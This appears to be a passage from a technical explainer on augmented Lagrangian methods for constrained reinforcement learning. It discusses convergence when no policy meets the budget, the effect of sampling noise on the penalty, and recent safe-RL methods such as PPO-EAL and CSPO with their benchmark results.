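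According to the proof's appendix, the method would then first find the closest feasible problem for B. The comparison argument supports this, because as the ratio goes to zero, the minimising pair approaches the smallest possible violation of B, and then the smallest violation of A compatible with it. The real car would brake at 5, falling 1.7 short, and comfort would affect only the choice among ways of braking that hard. That response is sensible, but the argument for it relies on the same unproved step about the changing ratio.

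If constraints in B conflict with each other, the method minimizes the sum of their squared violations, so the units matter again. A designer could add more priority levels, but the most important constraint may still be impossible to meet.

The other problem is that a growing multiplier for B doesn't show that B is unsatisfiable. In the coin-tossing example, the conflict with A pushes the multiplier for B up to about 7 after 1,000 updates, and it keeps growing logarithmically although the violation of B goes to zero. If B were unsatisfiable by 0.1 on its own, its multiplier would reach at least 1,500. The designer can tell the two cases apart by watching the violation of B, which levels off at 0.1 or more only in the second case.

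### Does the theory carry over to reinforcement learning?

CMDPs with finitely many states and actions are linear programs in the occupancy frequencies. The result of Andrews, Carpentier and Taylor for linear constraints therefore applies to them, including the rate for the objective, if the agent solves each penalised problem accurately enough.

*Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows how an agent can do this with policy updates. The weight on the cost, max(0, λ + ηc), changes with the policy, so the agent's reward depends on its own behaviour. Tools such as the Bellman equation require a fixed reward, so they don't apply directly. But the augmented Lagrangian is still concave in the occupancy frequencies, and Lu and colleagues use this to prove that K policy steps bring the agent within order 1/K of the best value.

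Their t-th problem must be solved to an accuracy of order 1/t², which takes about t² policy steps. Reducing both the violation and the loss of return to order ε takes about 1/ε² problems, or about 1/ε⁶ policy steps in total. The guarantee holds for the final policy, without averaging, and requires a positive probability of starting in every state.

The proof also requires that some policy meet the budgets with room to spare. It uses this margin to bound the optimal multiplier, which limits the number of steps needed to guarantee a solution to each problem, since that number grows in proportion to λ. When no policy can meet the budget, λ grows in proportion to t. The theorem for infeasible problems also requires an accuracy of about 1/t⁴ instead of 1/t². Together, these changes raise the guaranteed number of steps for the t-th problem from about t² to about t⁵. Convergence to the closest feasible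 problem is possible in principle, but the existing guarantees require a very large number of steps.

Inaccurate solutions hurt the reward most. The squared penalty stops the policy from flipping, but λ still diverges and magnifies errors in the cost estimates, as it does under the plain rule. An agent with noisy estimates would probably get close to the minimum violation and then choose almost at random among the policies there, although in theory the method finds the one with the highest reward.

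Sampling noise also biases the squared penalty upward. If the measured average cost has a standard error of 0.2, squaring the measured violation overstates the true squared violation by 0.04 on average. With η = 15, the same noise makes the weight on the cost fluctuate by about 3 from one batch to the next. A smaller η reduces this fluctuation but slows the approach to the minimum violation, because the speed depends on the sum of the penalty parameters.

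Neural policies also break the convexity assumption. In the two-valley example, an agent in the higher valley still can't leave it and behaves as if its violation of 0.5 were the smallest possible. The toy-car network wasn't convex in its parameters either, but it still behaved as the theory predicts. That is encouraging, though it is only one small example.

### Recent uses in safe reinforcement learning

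The 2026 methods that use augmented Lagrangians in reinforcement learning mostly aim to make training steadier when some policy can meet the budget. In *PPO-EAL*, Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) add a squared penalty to PPO and report better safety and reward than comparable methods on simulated balancing, reaching and walking tasks. They also transferred a policy from simulation to a real gear-assembly robot without further training. Their theory assumes that some policy meets every constraint.

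PPO-EAL's objective differs slightly from the standard one in that it always subtracts λc and applies the squared penalty only when the policy is over budget. In the risky-action problem with a budget of 2.5 and λ = 1/3, every p from 0 to 1/6 scores the same, so the objective penalizes violations but doesn't identify the best policy. When there is only one budget and no policy can meet it, the policy is always over budget, so the two objectives coincide.

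To damp oscillation, the method also adds k_d times the latest change in cost to each multiplier update. These terms sum to k_d times the difference between the final and initial cost. This sum is bounded, so it can't stop λ from growing when every update also adds a fixed amount for the violation.

Zhang and colleagues train a multiplier network with one output per state and adjust the penalty parameter η automatically. Whenever a measure of the overall violation exceeds 1/η, they multiply η by a fixed factor, up to a cap. If some states are infeasible, the measure can't fall below a positive minimum. Once 1/η is below that minimum, η increases at every check until it reaches the cap. The cap limits the squared penalty, but the target multipliers for infeasible states keep growing, and faster than before.

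Their convergence proof relies on the same proximal steps and needs an optimal multiplier to exist. The theorem of Andrews, Carpentier and Taylor doesn't need one and allows infinitely many constraints, so it could fill this gap. But it would still need Zhang and colleagues' assumption of convexity in the policy itself, which is strong for reinforcement learning. *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (2026) also assumes the problem is feasible when it argues that the augmented Lagrangian leaves the optimal policy unchanged.

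According to *CSPO*, using one parameter, η, for both the penalty and the multiplier step can make the multiplier λ grow rapidly and oscillate in deep reinforcement learning, so η often needs tuning for each task. If no policy can meet the budget, λ is certain to grow. With η = 15 and a minimum violation of 1, it passes 50 within four updates.

Lu and colleagues compared their method with PPO-Lagrangian and CPO on three Safety-Gymnasium robots, using a cost limit of 25 and five runs each. They removed the competing code's rescaling of the objective by the multiplier, which is a common adjustment. Combined with PPO, the augmented Lagrangian earned slightly less reward than PPO-Lagrangian on all three robots. On Ant, it earned 3,043 against 3,224, and its cost ended 2.4 over the limit. With SPMA, a newer policy optimiser, it earned 3,202 on Ant and its cost stayed 2.7 under the limit. All three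 limits were satisfiable, so the results show that the method is competitive in ordinary use. A direct test of the theory for infeasible problems could use the random CMDP from *Resilient Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, whose minimum violation is known.
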